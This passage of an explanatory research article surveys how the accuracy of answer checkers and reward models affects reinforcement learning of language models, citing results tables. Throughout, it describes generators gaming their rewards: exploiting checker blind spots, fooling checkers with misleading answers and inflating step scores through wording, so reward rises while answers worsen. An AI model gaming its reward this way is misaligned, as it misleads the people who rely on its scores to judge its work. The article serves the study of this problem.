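| xVerify-0.5B-I, trained as a checker | 82.5 | 78.1 |
| CompassVerifier-3B, trained as a checker | 90.0 | 84.6 |
| CompassVerifier-32B, trained as a checker | 92.6 | 87.9 |

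CompassVerifier-32B uses more than ten times as much computation per token as CompassVerifier-3B but scores only about three points higher on either test. General models with 4 billion parameters score much higher than those with 1.7 billion, but larger ones improve little on the ordinary test.

Scores on the hard version should be interpreted carefully, because a program that rejected every answer would score 70.9%. Math-Verify beats GPT-4o on this version partly because it rejects so many answers. On the balanced test, Math-Verify scores 85.6% on numerical answers but is close to chance on multiple-choice and text answers.

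Gupta and Joshi also describe an experiment by Yan and colleagues in which checkers that were at most 81% accurate made the generator worse than before training, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it. Large differences in accuracy thus seem to matter, but smaller ones don't reliably predict how well training will work.

### Training with a more accurate checker

Huang and colleagues tested whether better checking leads to more correct answers by training Qwen2.5-7B with rules alone and with three small model-based checkers. Each checker re-examined only the answers that the rules had rejected, which limits the extra computation. The table shows each checker's precision and recall, in percent, at recognising correct answers among these.

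The last three columns show the trained generator's answer accuracy with no reward model choosing among candidates. This is the average over GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 for the two mathematics training sets, and accuracy on GPQA Diamond for the science set. Before training, the generator scored 41.0 in mathematics and 36.4 on GPQA Diamond.

| Checker added to the rules | Precision | Recall | Trained on DeepScaleR | Trained on Skywork-OR1 | Trained on WebInstruct-Verified |
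|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 68 | 49 | 57.3 | – | – |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 73 | 62 | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| general-verifier, 1.5 billion parameters | 90 | 86 | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Adding the ordinary DeepSeek model to the rules raised average accuracy by 2.3 points and increased training time by 25.7%. Accuracy improved on all six test sets, and longer training with rules alone didn't close the gap. The gap was largest on science questions, where the rules miss about half of the correct answers.

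Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek checker more accurate, but the generator trained with it did worse. On DeepScaleR, the checker's rewards rose sharply after about 450 steps, while GPT-4o rated the same generator's answers lower and the generator's test accuracy collapsed. The table uses the best point of each run, so it understates the damage. The same problem appeared after about 400 steps on Skywork-OR1 and about 200 on the science set. RewardBench 2 scores also did not predict which reward models would train a better generator.

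TinyV is a similar checker with 1.5 billion parameters. It outputs "True" or "False" without reasoning and adds about 6% overhead to training. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 5,000 problems whose answers rules often misjudge, and compared TinyV with rules alone.

| Reward | HardVerify-Math | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 | 51.8 |
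| Rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 | 54.5 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that Xu and colleagues chose because their answers are hard to check. On the other three sets, the average gain was only 0.2 points. A rule-based checker also graded those three sets, so it may have missed some correct answers in unusual forms. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, the average gain on the same three sets was 1.6 points.

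### Why a more accurate checker can train a worse model

A benchmark tests a checker on answers that generators ordinarily write, but training changes what the generator writes. Suppose a checker always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, which the generator produces once in 10,000 solutions. A benchmark of 2,000 such solutions has an 18% chance of including one. A training batch of 8,192 has a 56% chance, and training runs for hundreds of batches. If the checker rejects the other seven solutions to the problem, the wrong answer gets an advantage of 2.65, the same as a correct one would. The generator then produces that kind of answer more often, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

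The checker can therefore be right about 99.99% of ordinary answers and still ruin a training run. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the studies they surveyed that the harm depends less on how often a checker makes mistakes than on whether the generator can find and repeat them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested how checker errors affect training by building specific errors into the checker for a simple task. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy was 85.6% with a perfect checker. Wrongly accepting one kind of answer reduced it to 0.6%, and wrongly accepting another held it at 64.3%. Wrongly accepting a third kind had little effect because the checker did so only half the time. The checker's overall error rate didn't predict which of these outcomes would occur.

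Huang and colleagues also tested checkers directly, with wrong answers designed to mislead them. The ordinary DeepSeek checker accepted about a quarter of some kinds of these answers, though it had caused no problems as part of the reward. Huang and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5-7B was too weak to find these errors, so the same checker might fail with a stronger generator. Larger checkers were usually harder to mislead, but Qwen2.5-Math-72B accepted 12.0% of the misleading answers on average, compared with 1.2% for Qwen2.5-72B, which is the same size.

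The checker most resistant to misleading answers was xVerify-3B-Ia, which gives its verdict without writing any reasoning. In a training run on DeepScaleR, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's, and the generator reached 21.7% on AIME 2024 after 550 steps. The best result was 20.4% with the ordinary DeepSeek checker and 15.3% with rules alone. Huang and colleagues think a misleading answer has more opportunity to influence the verdict when the checker writes out its reasoning. This favors scoring that takes less compute, but it is a single run, and a checker with a reference answer has less need to reason than one that must find the mistake itself.

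### When errors are random

Errors that the generator can't predict do much less harm. Let t and f again be the shares of correct and wrong solutions that a checker accepts. The average reward is then t for a correct solution and f for a wrong one, and the difference,

J = t − f,

measures the strength of the training signal. With t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, J is 0.8, so the signal is 80% as strong as with a perfect checker. At J = 0 the reward carries no information, and below zero it favours wrong solutions.

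The same checker would be much less useful for selecting answers to hard problems, where most of the solutions it accepts are wrong. But in training, random errors partly cancel out over millions of rewards.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) examined random checker errors on Python programming tasks. According to Gupta and Joshi, the generator scored 20.8 with a perfect checker. With J reduced to 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6 when most were acceptances of wrong ones. J alone therefore doesn't determine the score, and wrong acceptances seem to lower it more than wrong rejections do.

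In mathematics, Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed every reward for 40% of the questions, which lowered J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with all rewards correct. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions.

Results with Qwen models can overstate how much error training tolerates. In another study in the survey, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with completely random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards, while other model families gained little or got worse. The test problems may have been in the model's pretraining data, or the training may have strengthened a useful behavior it already had. Neither explanation fully accounts for the result by Lv and colleagues, because their generator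 stopped learning when they reversed half of the rewards. Still, 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that train a generator use a Qwen model.

How errors are distributed also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short programming problems. Training with the real tests raised the model's score from 0.487 to 0.900. The score is the average share of tests that its programs pass, apart from a small formatting penalty.

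| Training reward | Best score |
|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 |
| All results for a problem reversed, 10% of the time | 0.891 |
| All results for one program reversed, 10% of the time | 0.864 |
| Each test result reversed, 10% of the time | 0.854 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B predicting the test results | 0.871 |
| Qwen3-4B predicting the test results | 0.704 |

Reversing all the results for a problem changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability p, the average advantage is (1 − 2p) times the correct advantage, or 80% of it when p is 0.1. Reversing individual results is worse because it can also change which programs look better than others.

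The 4-billion-parameter judge hurt performance far more than any of the random errors in the table. The score of the model trained with it peaked after 39 steps and then fell to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Training with the larger judge came within three points of training with the real tests. Each judge had only one run, and the test set had 90 problems, but the gap between the judges is too large to dismiss. It also shows that a model cheap enough to use millions of times may not be accurate enough without a reference answer.

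### Rewards for individual steps

Step scores could help where final answers give no signal. If all eight solutions to a hard problem are wrong, an outcome reward gives each one zero. A process reward model can give a higher score to a solution with four of its five steps correct.

But the generator can learn to exploit step scores too. Gupta and Joshi cite work by Agrawal, Liu and Huang, who used a process reward model's scores instead of checking the final answer. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. They avoided this drop by using the process reward model only when every solution to a problem had failed.

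Tiwari and colleagues, also cited in the survey, trained a generator with a process reward model and then rephrased the generator's solutions. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of that gain had come from wording rather than better logic. A process reward model also becomes less accurate during training if developers don't update it. These results support using step scores to supplement an outcome reward, but not to replace it.

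Developers can also use the final-answer check to teach a generator to judge its own work. In *PAG*, Jiang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct without a separate reward model, rewarding it both for solving a problem and for correctly judging whether its solution was right. The trained model solved 62.2% of MATH-500 on the first try, compared with 61.6% after ordinary training. Accuracy rose to 65.2% when the model revised the solutions it had judged wrong.

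### When there is no simple answer to compare

Many problems have answers that are hard to compare using fixed rules. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses a model-based checker to train and test generators on such problems. It finds that a strong checker matters more for these answers than for competition problems, where the answer is often just a number.

If there is no reference answer, the majority answer can take its place. Gupta and Joshi report that Zuo and colleagues used this method to raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. At the start, the majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right, because most wrong solutions also differed from the wrong majority answer and were still marked wrong. The method is less reliable in long training on large problem sets. In one run by He and colleagues, the share of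 correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the average reward kept rising.

An occasional outside check can prevent much of this. Chen and colleagues, whose work is also in the survey, rewarded the majority answer only if a system could prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. On nine benchmarks, generators trained this way did about as well as those trained with reference answers, with averages of 35.40 and 35.56 in one comparison.

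Lean can also provide rewards for complete proofs, which have no final answer to check. Checking a proof takes much less computation than running a large reward model, and Lean rejects invalid steps. However, it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that reported 4,833 faults and confirmed 398 of them by computer. Some statements were trivially true, so a generator could earn a reward without solving the intended problem, and others were impossible to prove.

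Proofs in ordinary language need a reward model that can judge the argument, such as the one in *LeanPRM*. General models may be too lenient for this. The results for gpt-oss-120b in *AdvancedMathBench* imply a J of about 0.27 if it accepted every invalid proof it misgraded. That would be enough for slow learning if the errors were random, but they probably aren't, because some kinds of gap in a proof are harder to notice than others. Training would then reward a generator for writing proofs with those gaps.
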